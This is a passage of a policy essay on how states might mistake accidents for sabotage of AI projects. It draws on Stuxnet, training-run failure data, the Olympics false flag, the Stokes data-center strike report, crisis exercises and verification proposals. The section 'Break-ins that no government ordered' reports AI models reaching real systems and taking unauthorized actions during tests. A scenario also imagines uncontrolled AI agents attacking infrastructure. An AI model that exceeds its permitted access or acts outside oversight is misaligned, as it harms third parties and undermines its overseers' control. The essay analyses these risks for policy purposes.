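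Albright and colleagues doubted that bad parts were the cause, mainly because the machines had run for so long before failing. But in December 2010, months after researchers had found the worm, Albright's group still called it only "a reasonable explanation" and listed several open questions. According to Sanger, the CIA had spent years slipping faulty components into Iran's supplies, so even a bad part could have been sabotage.

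Zetter's *An Unprecedented Look at Stuxnet, the World's First Digital Weapon* describes an engineer at an Iranian contractor who came close to the truth in July 2009, when he suspected that a virus was causing errors on his company's computers. Scans found nothing. In January 2010 international inspectors, and apparently the plant's own technicians, still didn't know why centrifuges were breaking. Five months later a Belarusian security firm found the Stuxnet worm while investigating computers in Iran that kept crashing.

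Suspicion also disrupted work at the plant. When a few centrifuges failed, the Iranians shut down whole groups of 164 to look for sabotage. They stopped trusting their instruments and posted people inside the plant to radio back what they saw. They also fired staff, some presumably for failures the worm had caused.

Even the saboteurs had trouble assigning blame. The United States and Israel had built the Stuxnet worm together, but when it escaped from Natanz in 2010, officials told President Obama they thought Israel had modified it, and Vice President Biden was sure the Israelis had gone too far. Sanger reports that it is unclear who introduced the error that let the worm escape. A victim would have had far less evidence.

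### How often training runs fail

Large training runs often fail for innocent reasons, so an AI company that expects sabotage is more likely to mistake an accident for an attack. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a model on about 16,000 chips, reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, nearly eight a day. Meta attributed about 78 percent of them to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The chips work in step, so a single failure can force the whole job to restart from its last saved copy.

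Larger runs fail more often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) lists 678 unexpected interruptions in a more recent Meta job on about 32,000 chips, and estimates that with 100,000 chips something would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese company recorded 38,236 failures with clear error signals and 5,948 without them across all its training jobs in three months.

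Most of these failures do little harm. Software handled nearly all the interruptions to Llama 3's training, and only three required significant intervention by engineers.

Silent data corruption is harder to deal with. A chip gives wrong answers without reporting an error, and because the chips combine their results, one chip's error can spread through the whole model. Google estimated that this happened every week or two while training its Gemini models, according to *LLM-PRISM* (2026). In the Meta job on 32,000 chips, engineers traced 37 interruptions from corrupted or invalid numbers to seven servers, and each investigation took several hours to several days. In one case, 32 adjacent numbers out of the model's 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values.

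### Why ordinary faults would look like sabotage

A fault that comes and goes, affects a handful of servers and changes 32 adjacent numbers in a model could easily sound like tampering to a security officer. The cause is seldom clear from the symptoms. In one month of large jobs at ByteDance, Wan and colleagues counted 62 memory errors of the same type. Engineers' own code caused 41 of them, and faulty hardware or other infrastructure caused the other 21. Sabotage could produce the same symptom.

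Better diagnostic tools help only partly. When Meta deliberately caused about 1,500 failures to test its software, the software identified the responsible server in 97.8 percent of cases. But knowing which server failed doesn't show whether it wore out or someone interfered with it.

Some failures will also remain unexplained. Meta never found the cause of seven of the 678 interruptions, or about 1 percent. At the same rate, a three-month run with 80 failures a day would have about 72 unexplained failures. A few of them would probably coincide by chance with a diplomatic quarrel or a foreign engineer's visit.

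The more common unexplained faults are in AI training runs, the less suspicious a government should be when one occurs. Suppose its security service already sees a 30 percent chance that a rival is interfering with a run, and expects any interference to cause such a fault. If 90 percent of undisturbed runs also have one, a fault should raise the probability of interference only to about 32 percent. An official who thinks that only 10 percent of undisturbed runs have one would raise it to 81 percent. The engineers know the true rate, but the officials who advise on retaliation may not.

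The engineers may not be neutral, however. Blaming a foreign government is less embarrassing than admitting a programming error, especially where managers fire people for failures, as they did at Natanz. A Chinese company using smuggled chips might also find it hard to ask the American manufacturer to examine the faulty ones.

A government is unlikely to retaliate over a fault that destroys an hour's work. A large loss with no clear cause is more dangerous, such as silent corruption that has spread into weeks of saved copies. Engineers might eventually find an innocent explanation, but only if the government gave them time to look.

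### The forged fingerprint in the Olympics attack

A state that correctly concludes it was attacked still has to work out who did it. Investigators usually start with the attacker's code and the computers it passed through, then compare them with earlier attacks by known groups. Lin (2016) explains in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that they also draw on spies, intercepted communications, history and geopolitics. Identifying a machine or a group of hackers is partly a technical matter, but deciding which government is ultimately responsible also raises legal and political questions.

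Attackers can exploit this process, as they did at the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea. On February 9, around the opening ceremony, malicious software disrupted the Games' computers, cutting off Wi-Fi and taking down the website visitors needed to print tickets. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* (2018) reports that within days, different research teams had blamed Russia, China and North Korea.

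Researchers at Kaspersky, a Russian security company, at first thought they had conclusive evidence against North Korea. The files contained a "fingerprint" of the tools used to write them, which perfectly matched earlier work by Lazarus, a hacking group linked to North Korea, and nothing else in Kaspersky's records. But the motive and some of the attackers' other habits didn't fit Lazarus. When the researchers compared the fingerprint with the code itself, they found that the two didn't match because the attackers had forged the fingerprint.

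The match had seemed conclusive because a coincidence was so unlikely, but the researchers also had to consider forgery. Suppose investigators initially think there is a 30 percent chance that North Korea was responsible, and that its hackers would leave such a fingerprint half the time. If any other attacker had a 1 percent chance of forging it, a match should raise their estimate to about 96 percent. If the chance of forgery was 10 percent, the estimate should rise only to about 68 percent. Once attackers learn that investigators trust a type of clue, they have more reason to forge it, which makes it weaker evidence.

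In October 2020 American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over this and other attacks, according to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020). The prosecutors said Russia wanted revenge after its athletes lost the right to compete under their own flag because of doping. The indictment also accuses the officers of making the code look like the work of Lazarus, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Britain's cybersecurity agency blamed the GRU with high confidence, according to Silicon UK's *US DoJ Charges Six Russian GRU Officers For Cyberattacks*.

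Prosecutors have yet to prove the charges in court, but the case against Russia looks strong. The charges came 32 months after the attack, though intelligence agencies may have reached their conclusions much sooner. Few governments would wait that long to respond to the loss of an important AI project.

### Break-ins that no government ordered

In 2026 investigators gained a reason to consider that an AI system might break into a foreign computer without anyone telling it to attack a real target. That July, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, several of its models had gotten into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched more than 141,000 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found that three of its models had broken into real systems at three organizations, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

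Tarre (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* that Anthropic's models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. But a mistake in setting up the tests had left them connected. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident in August, in which one of Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions after the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

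The companies were slow to notice. McKerchar (2026), writing for the security company Sophos, reports that the earliest of the three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July happened in April. Anthropic (2026) later said its search had missed a fourth, from January, which it found only in August.

Suppose one of the victims had been a Chinese AI laboratory. Its investigators might have correctly traced the intrusion to an American company's model but wrongly concluded that Washington had ordered an attack. American officials would have asked the company, which might have denied involvement in good faith because it hadn't yet found the incident in its own records. If the company had corrected its denial several months later, it would have seemed to be confessing.

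The known incidents came from tests and did not start an international crisis. Companies keep transcripts of what their models do, which could give investigators unusually good evidence that nobody intended an attack. But the victim's government would have to believe that the transcripts were complete and genuine.

### The Robot Insurgency exercise

RAND ran an exercise called Robot Insurgency four times to test how American officials might respond to a cyberattack of unknown origin (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The 50 participants across the four runs, 17 of them current or former government officials, played senior members of the National Security Council. In the scenario, a huge cyberattack had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, killing 26 people in Los Angeles.

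The participants first asked who had done it, because the answer would determine how they responded to China. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted China in an international coalition. If the cause was an AI system acting on its own, they needed China's help quickly to lock down networks. They thought it would be very difficult to mobilize against China while seeking its close cooperation.

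They also looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and isolating data centers that might be compromised. But when they didn't know whether more attacks were coming, they leaned toward more aggressive responses.

In the second half of the exercise, set a week later, participants learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. RAND wrote the scenario to explore a loss of control over AI, so the result is not evidence of how likely such an attack is. It does suggest that a wrong attribution could lead officials to threaten the country whose help they most need. A real government might also have to wait much longer than a week to learn who or what was responsible.

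### Whether deterrence needs attribution

Wildeford and Delaney say nuclear deterrence worked partly because a country under nuclear attack would know whom to retaliate against. They expect AI to make other kinds of attack harder to trace. An advanced system could imitate another country's coding style and communications, and a swarm of AI systems might attack with no clear operator.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of losing a project can deter its owner whether or not anyone can identify the saboteur. Suppose a project would cost 60 and be worth 100 if it succeeded, but a rival had a 50 percent chance of ruining it. Its expected value would be 50, less than its cost, so the owner would do better not to start, no matter which rival might ruin it.

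The reply seems right about the decision to start a project. Anonymity might even make the threat more believable, since a saboteur who expects to stay hidden has less to fear from retaliation. (It can't be sure of staying hidden, and Lin argues that this risk is what makes it possible to deter cyberattacks.)

But the early steps on MAIM's escalation ladder also serve as warnings, and a warning needs attribution because the owner of a damaged project can't negotiate or offer an inspection without knowing who objected to the project.

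In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja also leave open whom the victim might retaliate against. The victim's investigators might see a 60 percent chance that China was responsible, a 25 percent chance that Russia was, and a 15 percent chance that criminals or an AI system acting on its own were. If the victim then retaliated against China, there would be a 40 percent chance that it was attacking a country that was not responsible for the sabotage.

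A state that has publicly threatened sabotage is an obvious suspect, and a third country could exploit this by planting false evidence against it, as the Olympics attackers did with North Korea. A country far behind in AI might see a conflict between the two leading countries as its best chance to catch up.

Iran's response to Stuxnet is mildly reassuring. Its officials publicly blamed "Westerners" in November 2010, but by mid-2012 Sanger found little evidence that Iran had begun to strike back. But Iran was much weaker than the countries it suspected, and a great power might be less restrained. If it openly retaliated against the wrong country, that country would know who had attacked it but not why, and might well conclude that the claim of sabotage was only an excuse.

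## The 2026 proposal to plan strikes on Chinese data centers, and the crisis exercises

In August 2026 Jacob Stokes, who worked on national security in the Obama administration, published a report on how AGI could change the competition between the United States and China. He wanted the US government to study how it might stop China from developing AGI, and the options he discussed included bombing Chinese data centers. The MAIM paper had described sabotage as something any state might do to a threatening rival, but Stokes wrote specifically about the United States acting against China. Within two weeks, headlines were presenting his report as a call for war.

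### Four phases on the way to AGI

In *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS, Stokes assumes that AGI exists or is imminent, without predicting whether or when it will arrive. He works through four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to achieving it, that country alone has it, and both have it.

A preventive strike belongs to the second phase, when one country is on the cusp of AGI. *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), an article on 华侨网, a Chinese-language news site in Canada, lists the options Stokes raises for stopping China: diplomacy, espionage, cyber operations and military force, including strikes before China has AGI. *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes him as writing that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". He is much more wary of bombing, which he calls the most dangerous option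 and the most likely to lead to war, according to *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps*, an article on the French technology site Developpez.com.

The report's four phases apply to either country, though Wilkins takes the "laggard state", the one that might sabotage the leader, to be the United States. Stokes accepts that American models are currently months ahead but worries about a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps in AI that controls robots. If the American lead lasts, China is more likely to be the laggard, and Stokes's discussion of sabotage then describes what Beijing might do to American data centers.

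Stokes also warns that the phases might blur together if the arrival of AGI is neither distinct nor observable. This is a serious problem for a preventive strike, because a government has to know that its rival has entered the second phase but not the third. If it can't tell, it might bomb an ordinary commercial project years too early, or wait until the rival has copied its AGI to other sites.

Stokes's remedy is for the US government to develop a technically sophisticated way to track the inputs to AGI and the performance thresholds that frontier systems reach. The inputs would be much easier to track, since an American agency can't test a Chinese model that nobody has released. He also concedes that the United States has not, for decades, organized its intelligence agencies to gather technological secrets. He makes this point about stealing AGI from China, which he thinks Washington should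 prepare to do if China gets it first, but it applies equally to finding out whether China is close.

Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state with AGI would still need to apply it to valuable tasks at a reasonable cost, which he thinks might sometimes be unworkable. This doubt weakens the case for the strikes his report discusses. Under the strike rule from the worked example, it reduces the benefit of stopping a real project, so a government should require a higher probability that the project is real before it attacks.

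### How an option became a demand

The report's executive summary recommends a scenario exercise on when and how Washington might intervene against a Chinese AGI project, but it doesn't mention bombing. It also recommends diplomatic channels with China whose agenda would include the possible arrival of AGI. Stokes thought the timing was good for such channels because the two countries' leaders had discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

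Stokes went further at an online event on September 3, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and others should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The next day, Wilkins summarized his idea in Futurism as "simply bomb their data centers to smithereens". Wilkins also wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, although Stokes says he is making no judgment about that. A week later, TechRadar ran the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026).

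Several journalists reported the strikes as a recommendation, when they had been proposed only as an option to study. *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, an AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, repeats that error, with a notice that it does not represent the OECD's views. All these accounts are based on one report and one event. An analyst in Beijing who counted headlines could easily conclude that support for strikes was spreading in Washington, which is the same mistake as treating repeated reports from one informant as confirmation.

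Small changes in wording mattered too. The Shanghai outlet 看看新闻全球眼 (Kankan News), in *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), reported that Stokes wanted agencies to work out what intelligence they would need to carry out strikes. That could be little more than a list of buildings and their weak points, whereas justifying a strike requires evidence that the target is dangerous. A government that set a standard of evidence in advance might make fewer mistakes, but one compiling a target list would seem to be preparing to attack.

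### Reactions in the United States and China

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that the strikes could start a war between two nuclear powers. According to 华侨网, he called it extremely reckless to attack data centers because of how China might use them in the future. This is the usual objection to preventive war, and it is especially strong here because almost any large data center might one day be used to train a dangerous model.

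The 华侨网 article itself accuses Stokes of using a technology that doesn't yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. It acknowledges that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but argues that discussing strikes so openly poisons the atmosphere. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (Guancha) ran the same opening passage on the same day in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), so the two articles are not independent reactions.

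Other Chinese responses included a Kankan News interview with Peng Jiahao, a researcher at an AI institute in Shanghai, under a headline that attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety. Hu Xijin, a former chief editor of a Chinese state newspaper, said that if the United States attacked Chinese data centers, China would retaliate beyond the Asia-Pacific region and fire missiles at the American homeland, according to the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網 (SETN), in *華府智庫籲白宮「考慮軍事打擊中國1處」*.

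None of these people speaks for the Chinese government, and Hu has a reputation for belligerence. Still, they saw recklessness, weakness or provocation in the report, and none seems to have treated it as guidance about which AI projects China should avoid.

### Whether public planning deters or alarms

Being on the cusp of AGI is as poor a red line as an intelligence recursion, because China's own officials might not know whether one of their companies had reached it. Those officials could more easily respond to talk of strikes by dispersing and hiding data centers than by keeping companies from crossing the line.

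Stokes was proposing research, not making a threat, and there is a good case for doing that research early. Officials who decide before a crisis what evidence would justify a strike may be harder to rush during one. Mary McCarthy asked for better intelligence on the al-Shifa factory only nine days before missiles hit it, when officials were already timing the strike to coincide with a terrorist meeting in Afghanistan.

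But even well-meant preparations can frighten a rival. *How China and America Can Move from Competition to Stability* (Swaine, 2026) describes a closed-door crisis simulation in which the American team thought it was signaling restraint, while the Chinese team saw preparations for combat. This is one simulation, but the misunderstanding is plausible. If news of a Pentagon exercise on bombing data centers leaked, Beijing would have to guess whether the exercise was a rehearsal for an attack or a study of when not to strike.

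Another reason for concern is Root's game theory finding, discussed earlier, that the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the race less stable. Frelinger and Mueller suggest instead making the AI ecosystem more resilient, so that the United States could withstand an attack or a rival's breakthrough. Resilience might also worry China, but it doesn't require Washington to decide which Chinese data center is dangerous.

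Public planning for strikes therefore probably does more to alarm China than to deter it. A single think tank report probably has little effect, because Chinese military planners presumably already assumed that their American counterparts had considered striking data centers. An official US plan would matter much more, and so would an official statement of the evidence required before the plan could be used.

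### Two Moonshots

The kind of exercise Stokes recommends already exists in a more general form. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes hundreds of simulations in which policymakers, company leaders, academics and foreign partners face a sudden crisis involving advanced AI and recommend what the president should do.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) report on six runs of an exercise closely related to the problem of false alarms in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*. Participants first received US intelligence reports that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the second part, a leading American AI company said it had passed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI, and asked for direct government support.

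Participants realized that both parts depended on technical claims they would have to judge for themselves. The first report was about a decision, and deciding to reach AGI in 12 months doesn't make it possible. Suppose a participant was 90 percent sure that Beijing had made the decision, but gave such a program only a 10 percent chance of succeeding on schedule. The chance of the program producing AGI within the year would then be 9 percent. Someone who remembered only "AGI within 12 months" might respond as though the chance were 90 percent.

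The company's claim should have been easier to check because the company was American and wanted the government's help, but it also had an obvious reason to exaggerate. If officials struggle to evaluate an American laboratory that is willing to talk to them, they will do worse with a Chinese one that isn't. Participants wanted the government to build up its own ability to understand frontier AI in both countries.

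Participants disagreed most about what AGI would be worth to whoever got it first. Those who expected a first-mover advantage favored a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. They were also more willing to consider steps that could make the relationship with China less stable in a crisis. Those who worried more about AI's threat to humanity were willing to give up some of the American lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

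Under the strike rule, the participants who thought AGI would be worth the most had the lowest thresholds for acting, and the same participants wanted to skip the procedures that might reveal a mistake.

Participants had many ideas besides sabotage, and often called for more investment, looser energy regulation and access to government data for American laboratories. Predd and colleagues report the range of arguments rather than how many people held each view, so their findings can't show which response would usually have won. The scenario also presented participants with a 12-month deadline at the start, which probably made speed seem more important than if the intelligence had arrived in fragments over several years.

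The order of the questions also depends on the scenario. In Robot Insurgency, where an attack had already killed people, Smith and colleagues found that participants first wanted to know who was responsible. In Two Moonshots, nobody had attacked, so the main questions were whether the claims were true, how much time was left and how much an early lead would matter. A government considering preventive sabotage would be in the second situation.

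### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising, an older exercise with a longer record, is a tabletop game in which teams playing governments and AI companies, such as the United States, China, Google and Baidu, compete to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024.

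In the games, companies usually lined up with their own governments, and races often ended with the losing bloc using military action to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reports only that governments that think they are falling behind "sometimes" turn to force. The facilitators don't give a count in their summary, so it is hard to choose between "often" and "sometimes". They say that running the games made them much more worried about direct military conflict over AI.

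Teams turned to covert action more readily. Cyber operations were widespread, especially for espionage, and the theft of model weights or algorithms was among the most common events in the games. Deception was common even after teams agreed to slow down. Disrupting chip supplies delayed AI without stopping it, and made the situation less stable. The American and Chinese players in the exercises Abecassis describes also relied on covert sabotage and achieved only delay.

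Teams in the games often reached transformative AI at about the same time, so several shared the lead. Fear of a single winner drove many of the attacks, and the teams that acted on it may have been responding to a danger that would not have appeared. But the rules of the game determine how quickly a laggard can catch up, and real laboratories may catch up faster or more slowly.

There are good reasons not to treat these results as forecasts. The designers built the game around a race and wanted it to raise awareness of catastrophic risks, so it is not surprising that races and catastrophes occurred. The findings rely on what three senior facilitators remembered when an independent expert questioned them, and people tend to remember a war better than a quiet game. The 43 games took almost 200 hours in total, an average of less than five hours each. Players who have to fit years of diplomacy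 into that time have little chance to ask for a second intelligence report, and they know that an attack will not kill anyone.

### What an exercise can measure

Exercises are fairly good evidence of what people ask when they can't verify a claim about AI. They can also show which responses come to mind first and where the government lacks expertise. If several groups of officials independently ask how long they have before AGI arrives and nobody in the room can answer, it is useful to learn that before a real crisis. Rich Girven of RAND describes the exercises as a way to bring structured feedback to a still largely speculative area of policy.

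The crisis exercises are poor evidence of how often a real government would attack by mistake, partly because there were few runs. If the true rate of attack in some scenario were 39 percent, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing no attacks in six runs. With 43 peaceful games, the equivalent attack rate would be about 7 percent, but that figure would apply to real governments only if the games were independent and the players behaved as real leaders would.

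The larger problem is that the designers decide whether the threat is real, and more runs wouldn't change that. In Two Moonshots, the designers wrote the intelligence that participants received about a Chinese program. The exercise could show how people reacted to an alarm, but RAND set the share of alarms that were false. Outside the exercise, that share depends on how many dangerous projects exist and how good the intelligence is.

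A different design could at least test whether players can recognize a false alarm. The organizers could write two versions of the same crisis, one in which the rival is close to AGI and one in which it is building a national cloud service, and assign groups to them at random. Every group would get the same first report, and later evidence would be available only to players who asked for it and waited. If groups attacked the cloud service as often as the AGI project, the organizers would know that players were not using the evidence that distinguished them. They could then repeat the exercise with a longer deadline or a required second source and see whether fewer groups attacked the cloud service.

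## Proposals for preventing mistaken sabotage

Officials can learn from an exercise how readily they act on a false alarm, but not what a real data center is doing or why a training run failed. Some proposals would help a state judge a rival's facility correctly. Others would make a state less likely to mistake an accident for an attack or blame the wrong country, and a few would mainly limit the damage from a mistake.

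### Declared training runs

A state is less likely to attack a harmless data center if it can check what the chips are doing. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) works through a deliberately demanding example in which the United States and China agree to ban any training run above a set amount of computation unless its owner declares it in advance and accepts monitoring.

National laws would require AI laboratories, cloud providers and operators of large computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A technical secretariat run by both countries would compare these records with inventories of chips. If they didn't match, the secretariat could ask for managed access, a visit with limits on what inspectors can see. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

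If American analysts saw a Chinese data center draw full power for two months, they could check whether China had declared a training run there. If it hadn't, the records should show whether the chips were serving customers. Daley notes that chips could use cryptography to prove what kind of work they had done without disclosing the training process.

The agreement would help much less with an intelligence recursion, because a company using finished models to do research might never start a training run large enough to declare. An analyst who suspected a recursion would therefore learn little from a company's perfect record of declarations. Smuggled chips would be another gap in the agreement.

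Daley also assumes that both governments would give up some secrecy to avoid being surprised. A country that expected a small lead to become permanent would have little reason to join.

### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests, but seismologists couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests, because verifying such a ban would have required intrusive inspections.

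Daley points out that each number reflected how much uncertainty a government was willing to accept, and that neither came from a technical expert. Suppose there were 100 suspicious tremors in a year, 10 of them secret tests, and that an inspection always showed whether a tremor was a test. Inspecting three tremors at random would give a 27 percent chance of catching at least one test, and inspecting seven would give a 53 percent chance. Seven is clearly better, but the calculation doesn't determine whether 53 percent is enough.

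An AI agreement would probably need a similar limit, because companies would not accept unlimited visits. But a limit high enough to discourage cheating could still leave false alarms unresolved. If American analysts had doubts about 20 Chinese data centers and could inspect seven, 13 would remain under suspicion even if all 20 were harmless. To address this, the agreement could let the host invite extra inspections of any site it wanted to clear.

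### What an inspection gives away

Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who studied why arms control is so rare. A state needs enough access to judge whether its rival is complying, but that access can also reveal weaknesses it could exploit in a later crisis or war. An agreement is possible only if the access reassures one side without exposing the other too much.

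This problem is worse when the inspecting state has already threatened sabotage. An inspector at a data center may learn where the power and cooling equipment is and which software controls it, and the inspector's government has said it might attack those things. By comparison, what an inspector learns at a missile base would matter mainly in a war that may never happen.

Inspections could still benefit the host. Suppose a harmless project faces a 10 percent chance of a mistaken attack that would do 50 units of harm, an expected loss of 5. If inspectors learned enough to raise the harm from an attack to 80 units, the host would be better off only if inspections cut the chance of an attack below 6.25 percent. A host that expected punishment whatever the inspectors found, as Iraq's leaders did, would have little reason to be open with them.

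*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests using AI inspectors because human inspectors would be more likely to learn secrets and leak them. An AI system would examine the code and commands at a site, then release only a short report or a verdict on whether the facility was developing a destabilizing model. It might also detect an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems conduct AI research autonomously, since it could read the instructions the models were carrying out.

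Its authors call the proposal speculative. The host might fear that the inspector had a hidden way to send out secrets, and the other side might fear that the host had tampered with the inspector. Errors would be hard to challenge because the inspector would give a verdict without evidence. If it checked 200 sites every month and wrongly reported a violation once in 1,000 checks, there would be about two or three false accusations a year.

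Vaynman and Tristan Volpe take a different approach in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They think AI is in a "dead zone" for arms control, because its civilian and military uses are so mixed that monitoring would expose economic and military secrets. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI recognizable, for example with distinct hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to earn more from government customers or to keep their access to markets. This could stop a state from mistaking a chatbot's data center for a military one. But a recursion could begin as a company's ordinary research, which would carry no military label.

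In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. A shorter race would leave less time for false alarms. In the worked example, 10 monthly reviews instead of 20 would lower the chance of at least one false alarm from 88 percent to 65 percent. But analysts would have less time to check each alarm, and Miles Brundage warns that speed already leads companies to cut corners on safety.

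Daley argues more broadly that solving one verification problem can worsen another. Better AI analysis of chip records would catch more violations, but it would also let a rival infer more secrets from the same records. If the host then released fewer records, opponents of the agreement could point to the remaining uncertainty and demand more inspections.

### A promise not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to preempt each other's AI progress, which is nearly the opposite of MAIM. Washington could make this its official doctrine and avoid using new AI capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. It could also work with Beijing on dangers both fear, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons.

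If Beijing believed the promise, it would have less reason to strike first out of fear. In the worked example, a state's threshold for striking fell from 10 percent to 5 percent when it estimated a 25 percent chance that its rival would attack first. Cutting that chance to 10 percent would raise the threshold to 8 percent.

Beijing would also be less likely to mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. If the official who wrongly thought faults were rare had started with a suspicion of 5 percent instead of 30, one failure would have raised it to only about 34 percent instead of 81.

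But a promise not to carry out covert sabotage is hard to verify. Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and he treats the pledge as a base for further measures. China has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and American officials have long been skeptical of that promise. A state that made the pledge Mazarr proposes would also give up whatever deterrence the threat of sabotage provides.

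### Resilience, and why it can look threatening

Resilience is the most important part of Mazarr's plan. He argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate after a first strike rather than on a constant threat to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller draw on the same history for their AGI Rideout strategy, in which the United States would make its AI industry harder to disable and develop ways to counter an adversary's rapidly improving military AI. The strategy is not meant to win the race or slow it down.

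Resilience reduces the harm from missing a real threat, though it doesn't help a government see what its rival is doing. If better defenses cut the benefit of stopping a dangerous project from nine times the harm of a mistaken strike to three times, the threshold in the strike rule rises from 10 percent to 25 percent.

Backups could also let a government restart a ruined training run within days, which would give engineers time to find out whether the cause was a bad chip or a foreign agent.

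Hendrycks and colleagues think some of these precautions are dangerous. They compare fortified AI projects to the missile defenses that the United States and the Soviet Union limited in the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. They warn that even rumors of fortification could make rivals fear a bid for dominance, and they want states to agree formally not to fortify their projects.

How alarming a precaution looks to rivals probably depends on what it protects. If a state buries a data center, they may well wonder what is worth so much trouble. Protecting power grids and hospitals from AI-assisted hackers has an obvious innocent purpose, since governments need those defenses against criminals anyway. It isn't completely reassuring, because a country that can withstand retaliation may be more willing to attack.

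Mazarr's suggestion to hide and disperse data centers is harder to defend because, although it would make mistaken attacks less effective, it would also make them more likely.

### Hotlines and the US–China channel

A hotline is most useful when a state has to work out whether a failure was an accident, or who caused it. The usual model is the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) describes them as a secure 24-hour link for notifications about arms control agreements.

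In an AI version, an American company might discover that its model had broken into a Chinese laboratory during a test and tell Washington. Washington would then warn Beijing, and Chinese investigators would compare the company's records with their own. A warning is better evidence of innocence than a denial, because a guilty government would also deny the attack. Suppose Beijing would otherwise put the chance that Washington ordered the break-in at 30 percent. If Washington would send an early warning in half of such cases when innocent and 5 percent when guilty, a warning should lower Beijing's estimate to about 4 percent.

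The main weakness of a hotline, as Al-Sayed argues, is that a government can pass on only what it knows. The superpowers controlled their own missiles, but private companies run frontier AI, and light American regulation leaves much of the reporting to them. Anthropic took months to find some of its models' break-ins in 2026, so even a well-staffed hotline couldn't have provided prompt warning of them.

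The United States and China have agreed to create an incident channel but have said little about how it will work. At their Beijing summit in May 2026, they agreed to new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former officials' view that such talks give Washington insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. This insight is a good reason for Washington to attend, but the prospect of revealing it gives Chinese officials a reason to say less.

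China and the US held their first dialogue on AI during trade talks in September, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that Trump and Xi agreed later that month to hold another round in November and to set up a channel for AI-related incidents. The two countries also planned a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

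The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that, before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of sharing testing methods and creating a direct channel for reporting serious incidents. But on November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what should happen after an alert.

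In Shenzhen, Xi urged coordination on safety while Trump opposed global AI rules, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterward that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement, and Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Keeping humans involved is sensible, but they can still act on mistaken intelligence, as they did when they decided to strike al-Shifa and invade Iraq.

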